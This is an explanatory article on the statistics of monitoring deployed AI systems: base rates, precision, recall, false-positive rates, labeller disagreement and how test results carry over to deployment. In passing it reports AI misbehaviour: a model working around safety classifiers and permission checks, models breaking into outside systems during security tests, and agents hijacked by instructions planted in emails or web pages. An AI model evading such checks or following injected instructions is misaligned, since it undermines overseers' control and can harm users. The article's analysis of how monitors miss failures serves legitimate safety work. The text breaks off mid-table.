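# Base rates and precision when monitoring deployed AI systems for rare harmful outputs

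## Failures, flags and the quantities that describe a monitor

Companies test chatbots and other AI systems before release and continue to monitor them in use. A popular system produces far more text than people can read, so software does most of the monitoring. An automatic detector scores each message or conversation for how harmful it appears and marks the high-scoring ones for review or an immediate response. When harm is rare, as it is in most traffic, a detector with excellent test results can still be wrong about most of what it marks, and the marks can outnumber the real harms many times over. Doctors have the same problem when they screen healthy populations for uncommon diseases. Estimating how often a deployed AI system fails therefore requires some care and a few defined terms.

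### What a monitor does

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "monitoring" to mean any type of measurement of an AI system once the system is in at least partial operation. A monitor, in the narrower sense, is one tool used in monitoring, an automatic detector that scores traffic for harm. It may be a classifier, which is a model trained on labelled examples, or a general-purpose large language model (LLM) that follows written instructions, usually called an LLM judge.

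Anthropic monitors its chatbot Claude with detectors that are also versions of Claude, some prompted and some specially trained, according to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). Several can run at once during a conversation, each looking for a particular type of violation. When a detector flags something, Anthropic may add instructions that steer Claude's reply, stop the reply, or warn or ban the account. Human reviewers work alongside the detectors. In *Our Approach to User Safety*, Anthropic acknowledges that the detectors sometimes flag harmless content and miss harmful content.

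A flag is the monitor's decision that something is probably harmful. The form of that decision varies with the product. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and Surzhyk (a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian), counts a case as flagged when the service recommends an action on it, such as blocking or review by a moderator.

### Harmful outputs and harmful requests

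If someone asks a chatbot how to build a pipe bomb and it refuses, the request is harmful but the output is not, so only a monitor that looks for harmful requests should flag the conversation. A monitor that looks for harmful outputs should flag a conversation in which someone asks how much of a painkiller to give a toddler and the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose. The request monitor should not flag that conversation, because the question is harmless.

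Published definitions of harm differ in what they describe. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (Egal and Taskin, 2026) audited 17 safety taxonomies, the lists of harm categories that classifiers, benchmarks and policies use. Of the 174 categories, it coded 104 as descriptions of the system's output, 25 as descriptions of the user's intent, and 15 as descriptions of the user's condition or the effect of the exchange on the user, such as emotional dependence. The other 30 were defined too loosely to place. All 14 categories of Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, concern the system's output, while all 14 in Anthropic's usage policy concern the user's intent.

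Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 conversations contain a harmful request and that the system complies in 100 of them. Harmful requests then occur in 1% of conversations and harmful outputs in 0.1%. An operator who trains a monitor on labels about requests and reports its flags as system failures has mostly measured how often users make harmful requests.

A failure is a monitored unit that is truly harmful under the written definition in use. If the goal is to measure how often an AI system does harm, that definition has to be about outputs.

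### The choice of unit

The unit may be a single message, a whole conversation, an agent session (one run in which an AI system carries out a task over many steps) or an account. The base rate is the true share of units that are failures, so the same traffic has a different base rate for each choice of unit.

If each of the 100,000 conversations in the earlier example contains ten replies from the system, and each of the 100 failing conversations contains one harmful reply, the base rate is 0.01% by reply (100 in 1,000,000) and 0.1% by conversation. If the conversations come from 20,000 accounts, the base rate by account depends on how the failures are spread. It is 0.5% if they fall in 100 different accounts. If they all come from the accounts of ten heavy users, it is 0.05%, which is lower than the rate by conversation.

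Real figures also depend on the unit being counted. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear among 0.07% of users active in a given week and in 0.01% of messages. For heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, the estimates are 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. These figures describe users' conditions rather than harmful outputs, but the arithmetic of units is the same. The suicide estimates, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, are not directly comparable because the user figure covers explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts. The time window is also part of the unit, since the same account has more chances to contain a failure over a month than over a week.

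The right unit depends on where the harm becomes visible. A recipe for a poison fits into one message, but OpenAI, describing how ChatGPT recognises context in sensitive conversations, notes that signs of risk can be subtle and scattered over several messages. Some misuse becomes visible only across an account. To detect it, Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together, which can reveal an automated influence operation whose separate conversations all look ordinary.

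Using smaller units gives reviewers less to read but gives the monitor more chances to be wrong. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, a harmless conversation of ten messages has a 9.6% chance of at least one false flag. Error rates measured on one unit therefore should not be applied to another.

Counts of banned accounts can mislead because an enforcement action is not the same as a failure. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026. This is not a count of harmful accounts, because the bans also cover breaches of the terms of service and use from unsupported regions. Users filed 398,000 appeals and won 42,000 of them, roughly one in ten. That fraction is not the error rate of the bans, because people who appeal are not a random sample of those banned.

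### Four counts and what follows from them

Once the definition and the unit are fixed, each unit is either a failure or harmless, and either flagged or not, which gives four cells. Here are the 100,000 conversations sorted into those cells, for a monitor that flags 80 of the 100 failures and 999 of the 99,900 harmless conversations.

| | Failures | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 80 | 999 | 1,079 |
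| Not flagged | 20 | 98,901 | 98,921 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

All the basic measures are ratios of these numbers.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate | Share of all units that are failures | 100 / 100,000 = 0.1% |
| Flag rate | Share of all units that the monitor flags, rightly or wrongly | 1,079 / 100,000 = 1.08% |
| Recall | Share of failures that the monitor flags | 80 / 100 = 80% |
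| False-positive rate (FPR) | Share of harmless units that the monitor flags | 999 / 99,900 = 1% |
| Specificity | One minus the FPR | 99% |
| Precision | Share of flags that are failures | 80 / 1,079 = 7.4% |
| Accuracy | Share of all units that the monitor sorts correctly | 98,981 / 100,000 = 98.98% |

When the base rate is the unknown that an operator is trying to estimate, it usually goes by the name of failure rate.

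Recall is calculated only from failures and the false positive rate (FPR) only from harmless units, so neither depends on how common failures are. Precision is calculated from all flagged units, both failures and harmless ones, so it falls as failures become rarer. For example, if one conversation in a thousand is a failure, a monitor that catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations will have more than 90% false flags.

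Accuracy is useless here because a monitor that never flags anything gets all 99,900 harmless conversations right and scores 99.9%, compared with 98.98% for the working monitor, yet catches no failures. A common alternative is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It leaves out the many harmless conversations that the monitor correctly did not flag, and is 13.6% for the working monitor.

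In deployment, the operator sees only the table's row totals in the monitor's log, 1,079 conversations flagged and 98,921 not. Treating the flag rate as the failure rate would overstate the failure rate almost elevenfold. Careful review of the flagged conversations separates the 80 failures from the 999 false alarms. The 20 missed failures are harder to find because they are only about one in 5,000 of the unflagged conversations, which nobody had a reason to open.

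### Scores, thresholds and probabilities

Most flags are based on a score, and the monitor flags every unit whose score is at or above a threshold. The four counts apply to a single threshold. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so recall and FPR both rise or stay the same. Operators make such adjustments. For example, Anthropic can temporarily make its detectors more sensitive for users who repeatedly break its policies.

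Two curves show how a monitor performs at every threshold. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against FPR as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. The area under it, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless unit, with ties counting as half. A perfect monitor has an ROC-AUC of 1, and a monitor that does no better than chance has an ROC-AUC of 0.5.

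The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall over the same thresholds. The area under it, PR-AUC, is again 1 for a perfect monitor. For a monitor that does no better than chance, it equals the base rate (*Performance evaluation of predictive AI to support medical decisions*, 2024), which is 0.001 here.

Both curves depend only on how the scores rank the units, so halving every score would change neither curve. Some uses, though, require scores that can be read as probabilities. A monitor whose scores have this property is calibrated, meaning that about 2% of the units it scores at 2% are failures. If the 1,079 flagged conversations had an average score of 50%, the monitor would be badly calibrated, because only 7.4% of them are failures. Calibration alone doesn't make a monitor useful, since one that scored every conversation at 0.1%, the base rate, would be perfectly calibrated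 on average but wouldn't help find failures.

The Brier score responds to both ranking and calibration. It is the mean squared error of the probabilities:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where N is the number of units, pᵢ is the predicted probability for unit i, and yᵢ is 1 if the unit is a failure and 0 if it is harmless. Lower is better. A prediction of 2% adds 0.0004 to the sum if the conversation is harmless and 0.9604 if it is a failure. With rare failures the plain score has the same weakness as accuracy, because the constant prediction of 0.1% achieves 0.000999, which looks close to perfect. The scaled Brier score removes that illusion. It is one minus the ratio of the monitor's Brier score to the score of this constant prediction, so that the constant prediction gets 0 and a perfect monitor gets 1.

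### Who decides what a failure is

Each conversation must be judged as either a failure or harmless. The reference label is the judgement that an operator treats as correct when scoring the monitor. It comes from a person, a panel or another language model, all of which make mistakes and disagree.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, had five language models, none of them a current frontier model, label the same chatbot responses as safe or unsafe. Each pair of models disagreed on 10 to 20% of the samples. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), GPT-5 mini's hate-speech labels differed from human labels in 13.6% of cases on an existing data set and in 12.4% of 900 newly generated texts. None of the errors in the new texts were on the outputs of two recent OpenAI models. Labels with that pattern of error can distort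 a comparison between systems as well as the overall rate. Experts also disagree with each other. Clinicians who graded responses to people in distress for OpenAI agreed 71 to 77% of the time.

The measured failure rate depends on the choice of labeller. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests models that answer using retrieved documents, had three automatic evaluators judge the same answers. LlamaGuard called 14% of them unsafe, ShieldGemma 17% and WildGuard 20%. The trends across conditions were broadly the same for all three, so the choice of labeller matters less to an operator who only wants to compare conditions than to one who wants the rate itself.

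A labeller is also a detector, with its own recall and FPR. Someone who reviewed all 100,000 conversations and mislabelled 1% of the harmless ones would report 999 false failures, about ten times the number of real ones. Correcting for this requires estimating the labeller's error rates.

When failures are rare, two labellers can agree on almost every conversation without agreeing on which ones are failures. High accuracy is uninformative for the same reason. Two people who each marked a random 0.1% of conversations as failures would agree on 99.8% of conversations but almost never on a failure. Statisticians therefore use measures that subtract the agreement expected by chance, such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues,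 2026), the LLM Command A judged the safety of the same advice in six languages. Its verdicts matched 98.67% of the time, but alpha was only 0.09. Alpha can be unstable when one label is much more common than the others, so it makes sense to report both alpha and raw agreement.

Some disagreement among raters is error. Oesterling and colleagues also studied 350 conversations, each rated by 123 people, and found that some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user had behaved badly, although their task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Better instructions can fix that. Other raters objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic, and the written policy did not settle these cases. Some differences came from what people value, and training will not remove those. A majority vote produces a single label in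 each case, without recording why raters disagreed.

Vague definitions matter most where harm is not obvious. Vishnubhotla and colleagues asked six LLM judges to sort 300 requests, for example for financial advice, into safe, dual-use and unsafe. Individual judges called anywhere from 13% to 81% of the requests safe, partly because the judge with the lowest share labelled most of them dual-use. On requests about violence, crime and similar matters, no judge called more than about 7% safe. A definition that leaves this much open does not fix a single base rate, and rewriting it can change the measured rate with no change in the system's behaviour. OpenAI warns that its own prevalence estimates may change materially as it refines its definitions.

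## How many flags will be correct

Before switching on a monitor, an operator can estimate what share of its flags will be correct from its recall, its false-positive rate (FPR), and at least a guess at the base rate. The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, which here is a flag.

### Precision from recall, FPR and base rate

Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the FPR, and suppose that the system has N conversations. Then b × N of them are failures, and the monitor flags r × b × N of these. The other (1 − b) × N conversations are harmless, and the monitor flags f × (1 − b) × N of them. Dividing the correct flags by all flags cancels N and leaves

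precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

A chatbot might have a million conversations a day, 1 in 10,000 of them a failure. A monitor with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag 80 of the day's 100 failures and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless conversations. Only 80 of the 10,079 flags would be correct, a precision of 0.8%. More traffic would not change that percentage, since ten times as many conversations would produce ten times as many correct flags and ten times as many incorrect ones.

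Some harms are this rare. Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring caught one of its models, Mythos 5.1, working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. That figure counts single completions, and only the cases the monitoring caught, so it is only a guide to the order of magnitude.

The next table gives the precision of a monitor with 80% recall at five base rates and three FPRs.

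| Base rate | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% | FPR 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 89.9% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 44.7% | 89.0% | 98.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.4% | 44.5% | 88.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% | 7.4% | 44.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.08% | 0.8% | 7.4% |

If failures become ten times rarer, the FPR has to fall about tenfold to keep precision the same. The table also shows why a monitor can do well in a test and badly in use. On a test set where a tenth of the examples are failures, about nine in ten flags from the monitor with an FPR of 1% are correct. When that monitor is used on the chatbot above, fewer than one in a hundred of its flags are correct, even though its recall and FPR are unchanged.

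Police in Cardiff got a precision close to the 7.4% in the third row. At the 2017 Champions League final, they scanned the faces of about 170,000 football fans to find people on police watchlists, according to Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms*. The software flagged 2,470 people, 2,297 of them wrongly, so its precision was 7% even though its FPR was only about 1.4%.

Precision falls further when the target is rarer. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, 2026) revisits an example from Caswell and colleagues (2020) about software that identifies the language of web pages. On balanced test data, the software finds a certain rare language with 99% precision and 99% recall. It is then run on 100 billion web documents, of which 10,000 are in that language, and finds 9,900 of them. But with an FPR of 0.01% it also returns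 10 million documents in other languages, so only about one result in a thousand is correct. Precision is lower than in the test because the language makes up only one in ten million of the web documents. If the test set held a hundred languages in equal numbers, the language would make up one document in a hundred, and the same FPR would give 99% precision.

In the worked case, the monitor leaves 989,921 conversations unflagged, and 20 of them are failures, or about one in 49,500. An unflagged conversation is therefore harmless with a probability of 99.998%. That probability is high mostly because failures are rare, since a conversation picked at random, without any monitor, is harmless with a probability of 99.99%.

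### The odds form

The same rule is easier to use with odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. Dividing the number of correct flags by the number of false ones gives

odds that a flag is correct = b / (1 − b) × r / f

The first factor is the odds that a conversation is a failure before taking the monitor's result into account. The second, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely the monitor is to flag a failure than a harmless conversation. For the monitor in the example, it is 80% / 1% = 80. The odds start at 1 to 9,999, and a flag multiplies them by 80 to about 1 to 125, which is a probability of 1/126, or 0.8%.

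This form separates the monitor's contribution from the traffic's. A better monitor has a larger likelihood ratio. The prior odds depend on which traffic the operator monitors, and they are sometimes easier to change. Doctors usually order a test because a patient has symptoms. Scientific American notes that a positive result means more for such a patient than for someone picked at random, because the disease is far more common among people with those symptoms. Dent and colleagues want language identification to use context in a similar way. Louisiana Creole has a few thousand speakers and is nearly absent from the web as a whole, but it is common in the online groups that people set up to revive it.

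The operator of a chatbot could likewise run a monitor only on accounts that have broken its policies before. If 1 in 100 conversations on these accounts were a failure, the monitor with an FPR of 1% would reach a precision of 45%. However, it would miss failures on all other accounts. Harmless conversations in a suspicious group also probably resemble failures more than ordinary harmless conversations do, which would raise the FPR above 1% and make the gain in precision smaller than the formula predicts.

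### The false-positive rate that a chosen precision requires

An operator may prefer to start from the precision that reviewers can tolerate, p, and ask how low the FPR must be. Solving the odds form for f gives

f = r × b / (1 − b) × (1 − p) / p

The last factor is 1 for a precision of 50%. With a recall of 80% and a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the FPR can then be at most 0.008%, or 80 false flags a day among 999,900 harmless conversations. For 90% precision the limit is 0.0009%, or about nine false flags a day, and for 10% precision it is 0.07%, or 720. As a rule of thumb for rare failures, half of the flags will be correct when the FPR equals the recall times the base rate.

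Deployed systems have had false positive rates (FPRs) far above 0.008%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a defence against attempts to trick a model into giving harmful answers, reports that an earlier version refused 0.38% of production traffic, which limited its viability in deployment. A refusal is a flag that takes effect immediately. If 1 in 10,000 requests had been truly harmful, at most 0.01% of traffic could have been refused correctly. The FPR would then have been at least 0.37%, about 46 times the rate needed for 50% precision, and precision could not have exceeded 2.6%. For any monitor, precision cannot exceed the base rate divided by the flag rate.

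It is also hard to prove that a monitor meets such a limit. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes a classifier that caught 94.8% of questions about nuclear weapons in tests, with no false positives. That result supports an FPR as low as 0.008% only if the test included tens of thousands of harmless examples.

Improving recall raises precision much less than lowering the FPR does, because recall cannot go above 100%. If the monitor in the worked case caught every failure, precision would rise only from 0.79% to 0.99%. Cutting the FPR by a fifth, from 1% to 0.8%, has the same effect, and the FPR can fall much further than that. With recall still at 80%, precision would be 7.4% at an FPR of 0.1% and 44% at an FPR of 0.01%. Precision can improve even when recall gets much worse. If raising the threshold cut recall from 80% to 40% and the FPR from 1%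 to 0.1%, precision would rise from 0.79% to 3.8%. However, the monitor would miss 60 failures a day instead of 20, so precision cannot be the only target.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this argument to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging evidence for something without considering how rare that thing is. Axelsson imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users, a million log records a day and one security officer who also has other work. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 1 record in 50,000 belonged to an intrusion.

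Grouping the records into events of ten gives 100,000 events a day. With an FPR of 1 in 100,000, the officer gets about one false alarm a day. If the detector catches every intrusion, two-thirds of its alarms are real, a precision of 67%. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, precision falls only to 58%. With an FPR of 1 in 1,000, the officer gets about a hundred false alarms a day, and precision is only about 2% even if the detector catches every intrusion. Axelsson concluded that such a system is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms, and that one should compare the number of false alarms with the expected number of intrusions rather than with the number of harmless events.

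He then found that several real detectors had FPRs in published tests that were ten to a thousand times higher than his scenario allowed. At those rates, between one alarm in ten and one in a thousand would have been correct. Some others came close to the requirement, including the best of those that searched for known attack patterns, but he doubted how well those results would hold up in real use. He acknowledged that his base rate was an assumption, and the 1 in 10,000 used here is also one. An operator without a measured rate should run the calculation for several plausible values.

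The phrase "false alarm rate" can refer to two different quantities in test results. Axelsson mostly uses it for the FPR, but when he discusses how many false alarms an officer will tolerate, a 50% false alarm rate means that half of the alarms are false, so there it refers to one minus precision. In the worked case, the FPR is 1% and one minus precision is 99.2%, so a claim that a product has "1% false positives" means very little until the seller explains what the 1% is a share of.

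Because the FPR matters so much, it makes sense to find out what causes false flags. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, returns to Axelsson's problem and argues that analysts should examine false positives as deeply as true positives. If a few recurring causes account for most false positives, removing those causes will raise precision more than any possible gain in recall.

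### Anthropic's self-assessment monitor

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a monitor that Anthropic has used since June 2026 and announced that October. After each of Claude's replies, the system appends a short instruction, and Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm is at issue, how high a priority it is for human review and whether Claude refused. Claude also explains its assessment in one sentence. This takes little extra compute because the results of processing the conversation are still in memory. According to Business Today, the monitor runs on a large portion of Claude's traffic and flags conversations for offline review without blocking anything.

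On the model Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. With 78% as the recall, the formula gives a precision of 44% at an assumed base rate of 1 harmful conversation in 100, about 7% at 1 in 1,000, and about 0.8% at 1 in 10,000. Using 94% instead raises the last two figures only to 8.6% and 0.9%, and the base rate of high-priority conversations must be lower than that of harmful conversations in general.

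The result depends heavily on which conversations were used to measure the 1% false positive rate. Zhang and colleagues don't describe them in the summary of their results, and the calculation above treats 1% as the rate on ordinary harmless traffic. If the test used harmless conversations that resemble harmful ones, the rate on ordinary traffic is probably lower. At 0.1%, precision would be 44% for a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and 7% for 1 in 10,000. If the test counted a conversation as harmless whenever the stronger classifier let it pass, some of the apparent false positives may be real misuse that the stronger classifier missed.

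The 78% recall also needs careful interpretation, because the reference labels come from a stronger classifier that costs more to run. Suppose all of that classifier's flags are correct but it misses one harmful conversation in ten. The true recall of self-assessment could then be anywhere from 70% to 80%, depending on how many of the missed conversations it catches. If instead most of the classifier's flags are false, which is quite possible when harm is rare, the 78% mainly measures how often self-assessment repeats the classifier's false alarms.

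Self-assessment runs after every reply, so it also matters whether the 1% false positive rate applies to each assessment or to each conversation. If it applied to each assessment, a harmless conversation of ten replies would have more than a 1% chance of a false flag. The chance would be 9.6% if errors were independent, but it would be lower in practice because each assessment covers mostly the same text as the one before. The monitor is designed to detect harmful requests rather than harmful outputs, so Claude will have refused in many of the correctly flagged conversations.

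### False flags per person

Even a small FPR per conversation can lead to false flags for many people over a year. Suppose a million people each have 200 harmless conversations in a year, and the FPR is 0.1%. If errors are independent, each person has a 0.999²⁰⁰, or 82%, chance of receiving no false flags. About 181,000 people, or 18%, would receive at least one.

Heavy users are more likely to be falsely flagged at least once. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 people working through outside vendors had around 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models, an average of 2,660 each. At an FPR of 0.1% per exchange, someone with that many harmless exchanges would have a 93% chance of at least one false flag, again if errors are independent.

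False flags are usually concentrated on some people. A nurse who asks about lethal doses, or a novelist whose characters build bombs, will trigger the same monitor repeatedly for the same reason. In the example of a million people, there are still 200,000 false flags, but they fall on fewer people. In an extreme case, 1% of people have a false positive rate of 10% and everyone else has a rate of zero. The average is still 0.1%, but only 10,000 people receive false flags, about 20 each.

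Flags may be concentrated in a small share of organisations. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that a set of interventions, which the company later withdrew, would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, the interventions would have affected at least 30% of it. The estimate covers all affected traffic, so it does not separate false flags from correct ones.

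Clustering matters most for rules that count flags, because repeated flags on one account are strong evidence only if they have separate causes. An operator might decide to suspend any account with five flags, reasoning that a harmless user is likely to be flagged once by mistake but not five times. If errors are independent, that is correct, and the rule would suspend only about two of the million harmless users. In the extreme case of clustering, it would suspend practically all 10,000 of the people whom the monitor keeps misreading.

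### Whether a monitor that is usually wrong is useful

A monitor with a precision of 0.8% may be worthless in practice if the people checking its flags stop trusting them. Research on operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested to Axelsson that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. He knew of no such experiments in intrusion detection, but he expected a security officer to learn to ignore the alarms, including the real ones.

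Flags that are mostly wrong can still carry information, though they are a serious problem when a tired person receives every one as an alarm. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a flag that raises the odds a hundredfold still leaves them at only about 1 to 100. The flag will nearly always be wrong, but it eliminates most of the searching. In the language example, a hit raises the odds almost ten-thousandfold and is still wrong 99.9% of the time. For the million-conversation chatbot, a reviewer has to read, on average, 10,000 random conversations to find one failure, but only 126 flagged ones. At five minutes each, that is about ten and a half hours of work instead of 833.

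Anthropic used flags in this way after its models had broken into outside systems during security tests, when it searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly records of testing and training, for further cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan that looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that the company already knew about and no others as severe. Counting one transcript per incident, about one in 2.3 million flags from the first scan was correct. Even so, a flagged transcript was about fifty times as likely to contain an incident as one picked at random from the full set, and the scan cut the material for the more expensive second stage by 98%. The scan's recall is less certain, because an incident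 that left none of the expected signs would not have reached the second stage.

Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. With a false positive rate of 1%, most of its flags could still be false.

Whether low precision is acceptable depends on what happens to a flagged person or conversation. Scientific American points out that most fire alarms are false, and that people accept them because leaving a building is a small inconvenience. The same article cites security expert Bruce Schneier's estimate that data mining for terrorist plots would produce tens of millions of false alarms for every real one. The resulting loss of investigators' time and civil liberties would be enormous. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma for computer networks, where acting on every signal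 is expensive but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It analyses waiting-time policies as a possible response.

At odds of 1 correct flag to 125 false ones, giving every flag the same response is worthwhile only if the benefit of responding that way to one failure is more than 125 times the downside of responding that way to one harmless conversation. A second automatic check has such a small downside that it can easily pass this test. If every flag came from a different account, banning accounts after a single flag would mean 125 wrongful bans for each justified one.

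## Testing a monitor so that the results hold in deployment

To calculate precision, an operator needs the monitor's recall and FPR, and usually gets them by running the monitor on cases with known labels. Failures tend to be far more common in these test sets than in real traffic, often making up about half the cases. This saves labeling, since at 1 failure in 1,000 an operator would have to label about 100,000 random conversations to find 100 failures. But several common measures change with the share of failures, so the operator cannot assume that their test values will hold in deployment.

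### Which measures carry over

Suppose an operator tests a monitor on 1,000 failures and 1,000 harmless conversations. The monitor flags 800 of the failures and 10 of the harmless conversations, so its precision is 98.8% and its F1 is 88.4%. In traffic where 1 conversation in 1,000 is a failure, the same monitor has a precision of 7.4% and an F1 of 13.6%.

Recall and FPR stay at 80% and 1% because recall is calculated only from harmful outputs and FPR only from harmless ones. They carry over only if the test contains the same kinds of harmful and harmless outputs as deployment, with each kind making up the same share of its class. For example, a test whose failures are all weapon recipes does not measure recall on dangerous medical advice.

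F1 looks like a property of the monitor, but *Steering LLMs?* (2026) writes it out in a way that exposes the class mix. With recall r, FPR f and base rate b, it comes to

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f × (1 − b) / b)

When half the examples in a test are harmful, the last term in the denominator equals f, which is 0.01 here. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the term rises to 9.99 and is larger than the rest of the denominator.

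A test in which half the examples are harmful can reward a monitor for flagging everything. Such a monitor has a recall and an FPR of 100%, which gives an F1 of 0.667 on that test. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors can predict an unethical act from an agent's harmless-looking early steps, and it pairs each unethical sequence of steps with an ethical one. The small model Qwen3-0.6B-Instruct scored exactly 0.667 in all five subject areas, which is the score it would get by flagging everything. That was higher than the scores of GPT-4o (0.613) and gpt-oss-120B (0.455). At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.002.

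### Recomputing the results at an assumed base rate

The remedy is to recalculate precision for the base rate that the operator expects. Bayes' rule does this from recall and FPR. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, give an equivalent formula that starts from the counts in the test:

precision at base rate b = TP / (TP + w × FP), with w = s × (1 − b) / (b × (1 − s))

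TP is the number of correct flags in the test, FP is the number of false flags, and s is the share of failures in the test set. In the example, w is 999, so each of the 10 false flags counts as 999, and precision is 800 / (800 + 9,990), or 7.4%. The large weight also makes the estimate fragile. One more false flag would lower precision to 6.8%.

PR-AUC needs the same correction at every threshold. The next table does this for a monitor with three possible thresholds.

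| Threshold | Recall | FPR | Precision if half are failures | Precision if 1 in 1,000 are failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 40% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 28.6% |
| Medium | 80% | 1% | 98.8% | 7.4% |
| Low | 100% | 10% | 90.9% | 1.0% |

Multiplying each gain in recall (40, 40 and 20 percentage points) by the precision at that threshold and adding the products gives a PR-AUC of 0.976 in the half-harmful test and 0.146 at the realistic base rate. The ROC-AUC is 0.987 in both cases.

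Siblini and colleagues, who work at the payments company Worldline, wanted the correction because the PR-AUC of a fraud detector had been falling over time, along with the share of fraudulent payments. From the uncorrected figure, they could not tell whether PR-AUC was falling because the detector was getting worse or because fraud was becoming rarer. Holding b fixed removes the effect of the changing fraud rate.

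The assumed base rate should be close to the real one. Siblini and colleagues ranked 30 models by several measures on four data sets with under 1% positive cases. When they assumed a base rate of 50%, the corrected PR-AUC ranked the models more like ROC-AUC than like the ordinary PR-AUC, because false positives counted for much less.

*PreAct-Bench* reports precision at a base rate of 8%, roughly the share of malicious queries in collections of real chatbot conversations. The paper describes this rate as only a proxy, because users' malicious requests differ from agents' unethical acts. If agents misbehave less often than users do, precision in deployment is lower than the reported figure.

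Even correcting to a base rate of 8% changed which monitor looked better. Gemma3-27B had beaten GPT-5.4 on F1 in the balanced test, 0.839 to 0.815, but its precision after the correction was 35%, whereas GPT-5.4 had raised no false flags. But GPT-5.4 missed 31% of the unethical sequences, while Gemma3-27B missed only 14%. No model met *PreAct-Bench*'s lenient standard of at most 25% missed and at least 70% precision.

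Another way to imitate rarity is to discard failures from the test set until only the desired share remains, but this wastes data. A test with about 830 attacks and 830 harmless cases would keep only 17 attacks at a 2% attack rate and fewer than one at 0.1%. Siblini and colleagues compared their formula with random removal of test cases, averaged over 1,000 draws, and got nearly the same values. Discarding cases therefore has no advantage over the formula, and a single draw can be far off.

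Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured how much discarding attacks widens confidence intervals. In an earlier version of their study, they had discarded attacks to reach a 2% attack rate, and the interval for one detector's PR-AUC was 2.46 times as wide as the one from reweighting the full set. Because intervals shrink with the square root of the sample size, discarding attacks widened the interval about as much as losing five-sixths of the data would.

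All this concerns the test set. Changing the class mix of the training data alters the monitor itself.

### Good rankings with mostly false flags

An agent that reads an email or a web page may follow an instruction that an attacker has planted there, such as to send money. Some detectors look for agents hijacked this way by checking the record of their tool calls, the actions through which an agent reads files, sends messages or makes payments. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of such detectors. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the cases in the mixed test sets, and no evaluation varied that share. Six of the eleven evaluations did not test on data from a second source.

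They then tested several detectors on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic agent sessions, using 831 attacked sessions and 825 harmless ones. The table gives the results for four detectors. AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta, uses a language model, here Llama 3.3 70B, to judge whether each action serves the user's request. Abbasi and colleagues calculated the precision at a 2% attack rate, and the same formula gives the other two precision columns.

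| Detector | ROC-AUC | Recall | FPR | Precision at 50% attacks | At 2% | At 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression on behaviour | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 74% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| Logistic regression on behaviour and tools | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 80% | 7.6% | 0.4% |
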